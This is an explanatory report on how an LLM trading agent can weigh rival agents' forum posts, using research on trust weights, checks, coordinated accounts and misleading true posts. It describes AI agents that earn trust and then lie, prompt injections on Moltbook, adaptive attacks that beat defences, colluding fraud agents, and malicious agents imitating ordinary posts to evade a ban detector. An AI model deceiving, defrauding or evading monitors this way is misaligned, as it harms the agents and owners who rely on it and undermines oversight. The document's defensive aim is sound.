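Here γ is the agent's attachment to its initial belief, α is its resistance to changing its current one, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent *j*. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose three honest agents think there is a 5% chance that S has failed, and a fourth, stubborn agent insists that S has certainly failed. If γ is 0.2, α is 0.5 and all four have equal weights, the honest agents reach 14.5% after one round, which is enough to make them switch, and they settle at 37%. If the stubborn agent's weight is only 2%, they settle at 9%.

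Abedini and colleagues fitted the formula afterwards to the beliefs that LLM agents reported over ten rounds of discussion. The agents didn't calculate it themselves, but it explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in their beliefs, depending on the model and task. When fitted only to data through round seven, it still predicted the last three rounds fairly well.

To set trust weights, the owner of the system gives all agents ten warm-up questions with known answers and squares each agent's accuracy. An agent with 80% accuracy gets a weight of 0.64, and one with 20% gets 0.04, so squaring widens the ratio between them from 4:1 to 16:1. The program then displays these weights next to the agents' messages, with an instruction that readers make them the main factor in their decisions.

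Abedini and colleagues tested this on questions about common sense and choosing software tools, with one attacker in each group defending a wrong answer. They counted how often the attacker led an honest agent to a wrong answer, using only questions that the honest agents got right without an attacker. In the last two columns, the attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly, then starts lying.

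| Model | No weights | Fixed weights, attacker always lies | Fixed weights, attacker earns trust first | Weights updated later, attacker earns trust first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed weights work well against an attacker that lies from the start, but they let an attacker that earns trust first do far more damage than it could with no weights. Averaged over the five models, the attacker's success rate is 22% with no weights. With fixed weights, it is 7% if the attacker always lies and 73% if it behaves well during the warm-up and then lies. Fixed weights are therefore worse than none if more than about 23% of attackers use the second strategy.

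In the last column, the owner checked a random fifth of the later questions and adjusted the weights. This brought the average back to 22%, the same as with no weights, but three of the five models still did worse than without them. In this test, the attacker knows which questions are the warm-up, which Abedini and colleagues consider the worst case. A patient rival on a forum doesn't need to know this, because it can post truthfully until a lie is profitable enough.

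### When nobody supplies the right answers

In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, the owner knew the answers to the warm-up questions and to the questions used for the later updates. A competitive forum has no owner who knows the answers. Zhou and colleagues needed the truth only for training. The histories their models read had no answer key, so the models had to work out which past answers were right. Gemini 3 Flash named the reliable peer in 92.5% of the science tests, but Qwen 3-8B did so in only 40%, where guessing would give 25%. Even a strong model can do this only for questions it can reason about, and the kiosk agent can't work out by reasoning alone whether S delivered to another kiosk last Tuesday.

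The agent has to check claims against its own deliveries and payments, prices confirmed by an exchange, and later events. Records grow more slowly this way, and many posters will stay close to their starting score. Scoring posters by whether they agree with the majority is unreliable because a stubborn liar can pull the others towards its view. The scores would then reward the liar and penalize whoever disagreed.

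Other readers' experience can help a little. Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the record of the agent supplying it. In their formula, a report that a poster made one true claim counts as 0.57 of a true claim if it comes from an agent with eight right and two wrong, and as nothing if it comes from an agent with no record. On a competitive forum, these reports are also posts by rivals, so the agent should keep them separate from its own observations.

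Random checks can replace part of what the owner did. If each check costs the kiosk agent 5 and it checks one post in five at random, it pays an average of 1 per post. A poster that lies five times then has a 33% chance of escaping every check. A rival that plans only one large lie has an 80% chance of escaping, so the agent can't leave its most expensive decisions to random checks.

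## Checking a claim and limiting what a post can set off

The kiosk agent can decide whether to check a claim by comparing the cost of the check with what it saves. After the rival's warning, the agent put the chance that supplier S had stopped delivering at 18.5%. Switching at once costs 40, and staying costs 55.5 on average. If the agent asks S first and gets a reliable answer, it pays 5 for asking and another 40 only if S has failed:

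$$5 + 0.185\times 40 = 12.4$$

Asking therefore saves 27.6 compared with switching at once.

### When a check is worth its cost

A reliable check is the cheapest choice whenever the chance of failure is between 1.9% and 87.5%. The estimated chance is 6% if only a fifth of posters are honest and 51% if nearly all of them are. Both fall within that range, so the agent doesn't need to know how honest the forum is before it checks. At the original estimate of 5%, checking would have saved 8, so the agent had a reason to check even before anyone posted.

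The saving shrinks if the answer may be wrong or arrives late. In the table, an unreliable answer is equally likely to be right whether or not S has failed. If S has failed, the loss of 300 builds up evenly over five days, so each day of waiting for an answer costs 60.

| Answer from the check | Average cost | Saving compared with switching at once |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, immediate | 12.4 | 27.6 |
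| Right 90% of the time | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Right 80% of the time | 28.5 | 11.5 |
| Right 70% of the time | 36.6 | 3.4 |
| Right 60% of the time | 44.7 | −4.7 |
| Always right, one day late | 23.5 | 16.5 |
| Always right, two days late | 34.6 | 5.4 |
| Always right, three days late | 45.7 | −5.7 |

Asking stops being worthwhile when the answer is right less than about 66% of the time. S also has a reason to hide a failure from its customers. If S never falsely reports a failure, asking is still worthwhile as long as S admits at least 43% of its real failures.

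A check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to facts an agent has stored, which could include an old forum post, and proves that a larger possible loss doesn't always call for more checking. If answers are right 90% of the time, the kiosk agent should stay without asking when the loss from a failure would be less than about 90. It should ask when the loss would be between 90 and about 1,360. It should switch without asking when the loss would be higher, because even a reassuring answer would leave too much risk.

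Wang and colleagues built a program that chooses checks this way and tested it on software agents with outdated memories. It spent 34% less on checking than a simpler version that didn't adapt its checks, and neither version let a harmful action through. In a second environment, it spent 21% less, but harmful actions got through in 7.9% of cases and the agents completed slightly fewer tasks.

LLMs that have to decide for themselves when to check a claim often misjudge it. Many assert things without checking them, but they also pay for checks they don't need. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a partner before relying on it. In 32 of these, the test wasn't worth its fee, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for it in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models bought 108 needless tests in total, 61 of which would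 have had no value even if they were free. Claude Haiku 4.5 also skipped 8 of the 42 tests that were worth buying.

GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no mistakes, so at least one current model can do the task. But the scenarios stated every cost and probability, which forum posts don't. In a separate set of scenarios, giving the models the exact updated probabilities fixed some errors and caused others. The kiosk's program should therefore calculate the value of a check instead of leaving that to the model.

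### What could settle a claim

Before it pays for a check, the agent needs to know what kind of evidence could settle the claim.

| Evidence | Example of a claim | Check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own ledger | "You never paid for last week's crates" | Code compares the claim with the payment record | Covers only the agent's own dealings |
| A public price | "Cola has gone up to 1.50 at the wholesaler" | Look up the current price | The price may have changed since the post |
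| A third party | "S has stopped delivering" | Ask S or another of its customers | Both may have reasons to mislead |
| Nothing available now | "S will raise its prices next quarter" | None | The agent has to act on its estimate or wait |

Ledger and price checks take almost no effort, so the program can run them on every relevant post. When no check can settle a claim yet, the agent should look for a small, reversible step, such as buying one extra crate.

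Posts are easier to check if they separate facts from argument. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes that agents send each other a set of claims in fixed fields, such as numbers and yes-or-no statements, along with a short explanation. A program can then check selected fields with little computation.

Making some claims checkable may not make a market more honest. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes simulated markets in which expert sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need. A rule that prevented overcharging brought little benefit. The buyers didn't use prices to work out what the sellers stood to gain, and self-interested sellers could still provide less than the buyers needed. On a forum, a rival can likewise give a correct price and mislead about something else.

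### Testing borrowed reasoning

A post may offer reasoning instead of a fact, for example that hot weekends affect soda sales more than holidays do. The agent can test such an idea on past data. In the 2025 forecasting contest, Zhang, Feng and colleagues gave each agent written rules for choosing relevant news, which GPT-4o revised, and a small model, Llama 2 7B, which made the forecasts. After each round, the agent handled its rivals' published rules in three stages:

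1. GPT-4o read the rivals' rules, some of them deliberately misleading, along with the agent's own rules and results, and drafted a new set.
2. A program listed every change from the old rules. It removed one change at a time and had the small model forecast a random sample of time series. If the forecasts got worse without the change, the program marked it as good. If they improved, it marked the change as bad.
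3. The agent kept the good changes. GPT-4o reconsidered the bad ones in light of trends in the data and removed those it still rejected. This second look kept the agent from throwing out too many new ideas.

If *E* is the average forecasting error, *L′* the draft and δ one change, the change is good when

$$E(L'-\delta) \geq E(L')$$

For example, a change is good if the error is 7% with it and 8% without it. The paper's formula reverses the inequality, which would mark helpful changes as bad, so anyone using the method should follow the written description instead.

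The table shows the average percentage error with and without parts of the system.

| Version | Electricity demand | Exchange rates | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full contest | 6.71% | 0.63% | 2.83% |
| Without stages 2 and 3 | 7.65% | 6.60% | 3.14% |
| Without misleading or selective posts | 6.79% | 5.61% | 3.00% |

Removing stages 2 and 3 also more than tripled the average error for traffic, so the tests seem to help. The huge gain on exchange rates mostly reflects how badly the other versions did, since a simple linear model had an error of only 0.92% there.

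The last row is poor evidence that deception helps. Its figures exactly match a separate baseline in which agents held an ordinary discussion, so the row probably shows the effect of removing the whole contest. If so, a contest with misleading posts and no tests did worse than ordinary discussion, and adding the tests improved it.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also varied the share of agents inclined to hide or invent their reasoning. The error was lowest, or close to it, at a share of 60%. They suggest that agents copy each other too much when most are open and mislead each other too much when most are not. However, the contest's final forecast is a weighted average of the surviving agents' forecasts, which benefits from variety even if some agents are wrong. Individual agents had an average error of 7.62% on electricity and 5.68% on Bitcoin, worse than the ordinary discussion. A kiosk can't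 average its losses with those of its rivals, so it has no reason to welcome misleading posts.

A rival could exploit a gap in the tests. If two changes express the same false idea, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the error stays the same and both pass. The program should therefore remove similar changes together. The method also works only for ideas that apply to past data, so it can't show whether S delivered this morning.

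### Keeping hidden instructions from taking effect

A post may change what the agent believes, but it must not be able to give the agent orders. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that an assessment of Moltbook's first 72 hours flagged 506 prompt injections. Researchers traced most of the injection activity they observed to one malicious actor. The possible damage depends on which tools the agent can use, so an agent that can only look up prices is much safer than one that can also send money.

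Rejecting every post that contains an instruction would exclude too many. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found wording that could prompt another agent to act in 18.4% of 39,026 posts, and much of that wording may have been ordinary advice.

Developers can mark forum text as untrusted or train a model to give it less authority than the owner's instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that existing defences reduce the risk but don't solve the problem. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences, including marking untrusted text, by adapting their attacks to them.

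A safer design limits what the agent can do even when the model is fooled. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a pattern with two models, in which the one that plans and uses tools never reads untrusted text. The other reads the text but can only return values. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* adds a plan that the system fixes before anyone reads untrusted text, and a monitor that checks every tool call. The kiosk could combine these ideas as follows:

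1. The planning model writes a plan from the owner's request, such as updating the risk for each supplier, asking a supplier when necessary and placing the weekly order.
2. A second model, without tools, reads each post and fills in a form with the supplier, the event and the date. It chooses the supplier and event from fixed lists and can't add free text.
3. Ordinary code takes the poster's account from the forum's records and updates the probability.
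4. The monitor refuses any tool call that the plan doesn't allow.

A hidden order to cancel every purchase from S would not fit any field in the form or any step in the plan. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also recommends labelling untrusted data with its origin, so that later checks can still detect that a claim came from the forum.

These restrictions prevent the agent from responding to events that the form and the plan don't cover. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) also points out that systems of this kind enforce predefined policies, so somebody still has to write those policies.

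The restrictions also do not stop lies. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) explains that hostile text can influence an agent's judgement without being mistaken for a command. If the rival falsely reports that S has stopped delivering, the second model will fill in the form correctly and pass on a false claim.

### Stronger support for larger actions

The agent should therefore demand more evidence before it takes a more expensive action. If an action costs *C* when the claim is false and saves *B* when it is true, the agent should act only if the probability *p* of the claim satisfies

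$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Switching suppliers wastes 40 if S still delivers and saves 260 if it has failed, which gives the familiar 13.3%. A large advance payment to a new supplier might waste 1,000 and save the same 260, so the agent would need to be 79% sure. The owner can turn this into fixed permissions:

| Action | Minimum support |
|---|---|
| Change an estimate | One post |
| Ask a supplier | One post about a supplier the kiosk uses |
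| Switch suppliers | Confirmation from outside the forum, or a probability above 13.3% if no check is worth its cost |
| Pay a new supplier in advance | Two independent confirmations and the owner's approval |

Trusting other agents more can expose more information, so relaxing these rules carries a risk even for posters with good records. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,488 conversations between an agent that held confidential data and one that asked it for help. In one scenario, a project manager needed only the team's total pay, but the agent with the data might also reveal individual salaries. The researchers set the trust level at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and counted how often the answer disclosed more than the task required. With GPT, the rate rose from 5% at the lowest trust level to 41% at the highest. With Llama 3 8B, it rose from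 5% to 71%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that more trust makes agents more successful but less safe. The evidence for this trade-off is weak. Their program loosened its own disclosure checks at higher trust levels, which caused part of the increase in leaks. The three success rates they report for Llama are identical to its exposure rates, so they aren't separate evidence of a benefit. The experiment also measured only leaks, not whether agents believed false claims. The kiosk agent can avoid much of the problem by deciding what to believe separately from what to disclose. For example, it can believe a rival's report about S without telling the rival how much stock it has.

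Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose a system that scores each agent on five aspects of trust, including the accuracy of its claims and how cooperatively it behaves. A low score for accuracy lowers the others, and the overall score stays close to the lowest of the five. An agent receives a permission only if its overall score and the individual scores that permission depends on are high enough. The system recalculates the scores at every step and withdraws the permission as soon as one of them falls too low.

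With two equally weighted aspects, a poster might score 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for cooperation. If the accuracy problem reduces the cooperation score to 0.585, the formula gives an overall score of 0.34, which is below the cut-off of 0.55 that Nipu and colleagues use in their simulation. A plain average of the original scores would be 0.6, which would pass. A poster therefore can't make up for false claims by being helpful. On a forum, the reader could use the scores to decide which actions each poster's claims can set off.

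Nipu and colleagues support the design with proofs and a numerical simulation of a single agent, with no LLMs. When the agent's accuracy collapsed, the system withdrew its permission after 3.1 steps on average. But with their settings, the accuracy score would fall only from about 0.75 to 0.68 in three steps, so the overall score must already have been close to the cut-off. An honest agent could lose its permissions after a few unlucky mistakes. The system also needs regular evidence about each agent's accuracy, which is hard to get when many claims never settle.

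### Recording why a belief changed

If the kiosk loses money after a post, its owner needs to find out which claim caused the loss. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose storing beliefs outside the LLM and checking each change before it takes effect. The LLM suggests the change, and the surrounding program records:

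- the claim, and how strongly the agent would believe it after the change
- the passages that support it
- the sender, the time and the original source
- signs of pressure, such as urgency or appeals to authority
- the decision about the change

The program can accept the change, reduce it, hold it until somebody verifies the claim, or reject it. While a change is on hold, the agent can't act on it or pass it on. The largest change it allows is

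$$B = \eta\,Q\,(1-u)(1-r)$$

where *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the uncertainty about the claim, *r* is the risk that the message is trying to pressure the reader, and η sets the overall scale. Suppose the rival's post persuades the LLM to raise the chance that S has failed from 5% to 90%. If *Q* is 0.4, *u* is 0.5, *r* is 0.2 and η is 1, the program allows an increase of at most 16 percentage points, to 21%. The increase to 18.5% from Bayes' rule would pass unchanged. The limit mainly protects the agent when the LLM proposes a jump that the evidence doesn't support.

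An auditor can use the log to see which post changed a belief, whether several reports came from the same source, and whether many small changes added up to a large one. In Ren and colleagues' hypothetical example, an auditor could trace the share purchase on day 5 to the altered headline from day 1. The owner could then correct the belief and look for other decisions that relied on it.

Li and colleagues tested the system over four rounds with GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. Without the system, the agent adopted an unsafe belief in 74 of 240 attacks. Accepting only verified sources reduced this to 24, and the full system reduced it to zero without blocking any of 219 legitimate changes. When the researchers removed the checks for shared sources and accumulated changes, the number returned to 74. However, they had designed the attacks around these weaknesses and didn't test forged source records.

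In a separate test with deceptive requests that included images, a stricter setting reduced the share of deceptive cases in which the system let through an unsafe response from 6.7% to 1.8%. But it also blocked more of the harmless cases, 18.7% instead of 3.0%. A kiosk using the stricter setting could ignore almost one true warning in five.

The log shows where a belief came from, but not whether it is true. It also covers only the beliefs that the program stores. If the model that places orders can read the post directly, it can act on the post without leaving an entry in the log.

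## Recognising coordinated posts and true posts that mislead

Soon after the rival's warning, two more accounts post that supplier S has stopped delivering. The first post raised the kiosk agent's estimate from 5% to 18.5% because it multiplied the odds by 4.31. If the agent treats all three posts as independent, it multiplies by 4.31 three times:

$$\frac{5}{95}\times 4.31^3 = 4.2$$

Odds of 4.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 81%. But if one owner wrote all three posts, the second and third add no evidence, and the estimate should stay near 18.5%. It should fall further once the agent discovers the common owner, because an honest owner has little reason to post the same warning under three names.

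Sybil accounts are accounts that one party runs and presents as independent, and they can change what the agent does. For a rival with a strong motive to mislead, the likelihood ratio was only 1.5, so one post raises the probability to 7.3% and the agent stays with S. Three posts counted as independent evidence raise it to 15.1%, which is above the 13.3% at which switching becomes cheaper. The rival can therefore cause a needless switch by opening two extra accounts, which cost almost nothing unless the forum charges for them.

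### How much a repeated claim is worth

Many posts are neither copies nor fully independent. Two posters may have read the same notice, or they may run on the same model and misread it in the same way. If *r* is the correlation between posters' errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same), *n* posts are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Ten posts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. At that correlation, no number of posts can be worth more than two. The agent raises the likelihood ratio to the power of *n*_eff and then updates as before.

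| Posts that S has failed | Probability if *r* = 0 | Probability if *r* = 0.5 | Probability if *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 81% | 32% | 18.5% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 43% | 18.5% |

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that the formula is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, if all the errors have the same spread and every pair has the same correlation. For yes-or-no reports, it is an approximation. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives an example in which three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 1.70 independent ones by exact calculation, while the formula gives 1.88.

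A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for similar models that judge the same material. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors of 21 LLM judges and found an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. But kiosks that each waited for their own delivery have separate evidence, even if they all run on the same model, so the agent should base *r* mainly on what each poster observed.

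An agent can't work out *r* from the posts alone. Bara proves this with two agreeing reports, each right 70% of the time, about a claim that was equally likely to be true or false beforehand. The claim is 70% likely to be true if the second report is a copy of the first, and 84.5% likely if the reports are independent. The texts are identical in both cases, so any estimate based only on them will be off by at least seven percentage points in one case.

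### Whether models notice copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave models news reports about invented people, so the models couldn't know which claims were true. After one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims and phi4 accepted 21%. After three identical reports from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. When the three copies came from a single outlet, the figures were 0% and 62%. The copies were more convincing when they appeared under different names, which Sybil accounts provide.

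Telling the models that the reports were reprints of one story cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 76% to zero, but made no clear difference to Llama or phi4. Newer models can do better when told how the reports are related. When Shao and colleagues specified exactly how the reports depended on each other, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted them almost perfectly, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 still treated three copies as 2.9 separate reports.

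The kiosk's program should estimate *r* and do the calculation itself rather than rely on a blanket rule to count each source once. That rule helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the rule, so they also did worse with independent reports.

The program can also remove copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims, showing phi4 only one report from each group of linked articles. Phi4 had accepted 57% to 67% of false claims, and this fell to 9% for plain copies and 14% for copies reworded by an LLM. Text matching linked none of 200 reworded copies to their originals. It worked better to link two reports if the later one mentioned no person, place or organisation that was missing from the earlier one. Liars can get around this test by inventing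 details, and phi4 still accepted 34% of false claims when they did.

### Signs of a common owner

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had an unusually clear case of coordinated posting. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts wrote 131,399 of 405,707 comments, or 32.4%. In 877 cases, two or more of the four commented on the same post, with a median gap of 12 seconds. Of their comments with a usable date, 99.8% appeared on a single day. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts. According to Zhang, Mei and colleagues, three of them also wrote three of the network's four highest-scoring posts.

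The 12-second gap would prove little by itself. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 90.3% of posts received their first reply within a minute, so unrelated agents could comment within seconds of each other. Many agents there also wake on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, and two honest agents with the same schedule could repeatedly post at the same time. Li's case is convincing because the short gaps recurred on hundreds of posts and came with a very large burst of comments.

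Other operations are harder to spot. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found at least one sign of coordination, such as duplicate text or numbered names, in 13.7% of agents. One operation posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names. Li also cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 people owned the network's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. A reader on such a forum shouldn't assume that two accounts belong to different people.

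Accounts can coordinate without a script. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Southern California, simulated a social network of 50 agents. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, but nobody told them how to coordinate. In one version, they knew only this goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to agree on a strategy.

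| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group's re-shares that went to its own members | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
| Similarity of wording | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The agents supported each other about as much when they knew their teammates as when they planned together. USC's own account, Ballon's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), reports consistent results with 500 agents. In it, the researchers advise looking less at single posts and more at how accounts behave together.

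That advice is harder to follow in a market. Even the agents that didn't know their teammates wrote very similar posts and mostly re-shared each other, so a shared goal can produce these signs without a shared plan. The ordinary agents had varied personalities and opposing politics, which made them easy to tell apart from the agents that shared a goal. Honest kiosks are likely to vary less, because they all sell snacks and many may run on the same model.

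| Sign | Why honest agents may show it | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Posts appear close together | They wake on the same schedule or react to the same news | The same accounts appear together far more often than others on that schedule |
| Wording is similar | The same model writes similar sentences | Nobody adds an observation, or several accounts report the same invented delivery |
| Accounts endorse each other | The same model prefers the same posts, and honest agents support reports they can confirm | Accounts endorse claims before they could have checked them |
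| Accounts hold similar positions in the market | Neighbouring kiosks use the same suppliers and gain from the same news | One party funds the accounts, or they never compete with each other |

Agents can make the same mistake without coordinating. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models that share a developer or architecture are more likely to make the same errors. Two honest agents might both misread a supplier's notice, but they are unlikely to invent the same delivery at the same hour.

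The source of an account's funds can be better evidence of coordination than the wording of its posts. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined reviewers on three blockchains that use ERC-8004, the proposed identity standard for agents. It flagged groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. These groups made up 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers on the three blockchains. Some of the flagged reviewers may be honest, since an exchange could also be the first to fund many unrelated customers.

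A statistical test can produce a false alarm too. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, studied agents that had used a small German wiki to pass each other answers to research tasks. His first test found strong evidence that different agents were editing pages at about the same time. But the program had discarded every pair of edits by the same agent, so the test could give no other result. After he corrected it, edits close together in time came from the same agent more often than chance would predict. The corrected test missed the coordination even though it was obvious from the text, where nearly a third of the edits contained messages meant for other agents.

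To avoid the first error, the kiosk's program should collect all posts that appear close together, whoever wrote them. It can then shuffle the account names many times and check whether the suspected accounts post close together more often than they do in the shuffled data. It should shuffle accounts on the same schedule only with each other.

The agent often doesn't need to determine who owns the accounts, because asking S is the cheapest choice at both 18.5% and 81%. Ownership matters more when no check is available or when the agent's own rules require two independent confirmations. If the agent can't establish that two posters made separate observations, it should count their posts as one confirmation, but it shouldn't lower either poster's reputation score on suspicion alone.

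### How much harm a coordinated group can do

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 28 types of online fraud, including false investments, fake charities and invented debts. In the main experiments, ten malicious agents tried to get money from 100 honest ones on a simulated social network. They could post publicly and send private messages. When the malicious agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and could plan together in private, they defrauded 41% of the honest agents, compared with 17% without private planning.

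The honest agents ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, a 2024 model, so current models would probably lose less. Malicious agents running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of the Qwen agents but only 1% of honest agents that also ran on DeepSeek-V3. The increase from 17% to 41% is more informative than either figure alone, although it comes from a single pair of settings.

Several accounts often worked on the same target. With DeepSeek-R1, 41% of targets heard privately from at least two malicious agents, compared with 6% for the less successful DeepSeek-V3. If several strangers recommend the same deal to the kiosk agent, it should suspect that they are working together.

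Fraud also succeeded more often in longer private conversations. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.8% of them within five rounds and in 60.2% within forty. Ren, Zheng and colleagues suggest that honest agents become less vigilant during long exchanges, but more rounds also give a fraudster more attempts. If the risk stayed at 10.8% in every five rounds, 59.9% of conversations would end in fraud within forty, almost exactly the observed figure. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose from 10.2% to 76.5%, where a constant risk would give 57.7%, so vigilance may have fallen there. Limiting the length of private negotiations helps under either explanation.

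The benchmark also tested three defences. The table shows the results against DeepSeek-V3.

| Defence | Honest agents defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on malicious posts and chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| An LLM monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| All honest agents warn each other | 2% | 12.5% |

The benefit of warning labels is doubtful, because the same setup without a defence produced 11% in the main results and 15% here. The other two effects are much larger. The monitor caught 74.5% of the malicious agents and banned no honest ones, but it didn't have to distinguish a group of fraudsters from honest competitors in the same trade. Sharing warnings worked almost as well when only half of the honest agents took part, but rivals on a competitive forum could post false warnings.

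Malicious groups also adapt. In an earlier study by much of the same team, *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), agents that had seen others banned began to imitate ordinary posts, and the detector's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.3%. This drop is more serious than it looks, because a detector that never flagged anyone would have scored 90%, the share of agents that were honest at the start.

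### True posts that lead to a false conclusion

Coordinated accounts can mislead a reader without posting anything false. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with rumours and true tweets about six news events. An automated team chose and arranged fragments of the tweets to suggest a rumour, then posted them from several accounts. The models that read these posts had the role of neutral analysts.

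On average, eight proprietary models accepted the rumour in 74.4% of cases and six open models in 70.6%. The selection and arrangement of the posts mattered. For one event, the success rate was 77.0% when the full team prepared the posts and 26.8% when a single model did. Asking two small models to reason step by step made them slightly more likely to accept the rumour.

These rates may overstate the problem for current models. The rate for Anthropic's small Haiku models fell from 91.5% with Claude 3 to 42.4% with Claude 4.5, and nobody tested newer models. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than known to be false. An LLM also checked whether the fragments were still true, and the team could make them vaguer than the original tweets.

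Checking each post doesn't stop this attack, because the false claim isn't in any of them and readers infer it by connecting the posts. A second opinion from someone who saw the same selection helps little. Hu and colleagues tried a majority vote among several models and a separate LLM judge that could also read the original posts, and both still accepted the rumour more than half the time.

The kiosk agent could make the same mistake with S. Suppose S makes 60 deliveries a week and normally misses 5% of them, independently of one another. Three accounts each truthfully report a missed delivery. If the agent treated the accounts as a random sample of customers, it would calculate that three misses out of three had a probability of 0.0125% when S was operating normally, and it would conclude that S had almost certainly failed.

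But a rival that searched all 60 deliveries for misses would find at least three in 58% of normal weeks, and would certainly find them if S had failed. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1/0.58, or about 1.7, which raises the estimate from 5% to about 8%. An honest poster who knew about all 60 deliveries would have mentioned that most of them arrived.

A useful question for the agent is therefore what an honest poster would also have mentioned. It can apply the question as follows:

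1. Write down the conclusion that the posts suggest, and check whether any post actually states it.
2. List the facts that would weaken this conclusion and that the posters probably know, such as later deliveries, a public holiday or the total number of orders.
3. Look for these facts outside the forum, or ask the posters about them.

The agent should consider a poster's motives when interpreting its silence. Suppose a poster reports that a delivery of crates didn't arrive on Monday, then posts nothing more. If the poster is honest and would mention a late arrival 90% of the time, its silence is ten times as likely if the crates never came as if they came on Tuesday. A rival that never mentions good news would be silent in both cases, so the agent can't tell from its silence whether the crates came.

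Hu and colleagues suggest several defences, such as tracing which posts support each step from evidence to conclusion, but they didn't test any, and this question is also untested. But if the kiosk agent asks publicly how many of the week's deliveries arrived, a rival that wants to keep up the false impression has to refuse to answer or give a false number, which S and its other customers can correct.

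## What too much trust and too much doubt do to a market

Believing a false report and ignoring a true one both do the most harm when many agents make the same mistake together. If one kiosk believes a false report that supplier S has stopped delivering, it spends 40 on a needless switch. If all 20 kiosks in a district believe it, they spend 800 in total, the remaining suppliers may run short, and S loses 20 customers at once. S could even go out of business, which would make the report true. If all 20 ignore a true report, their shelves go empty in the same week.

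### Errors that don't cancel out

In a large market, one trader's mistakes often offset another's. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues work out when this stops happening. In their model, the price moves each round by the average of what *N* traders do, and each trader's action has two parts:

$$a_i = \lambda_i G + r_i$$

*G* is the gap between the asset's true value and its price, and λᵢ is how strongly the trader responds to that gap. The remainder, *r*ᵢ, covers everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or a comment. If the remainders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

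$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as more traders join. The second is a floor that stays the same however many there are.

To estimate the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios and removed each model's response to the gap. What remained had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and the floor was 0.010. By the formula, averaging ten such traders would lower the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if the traders were independent. Averaging a hundred of the LLM traders would bring it only slightly below 0.011.

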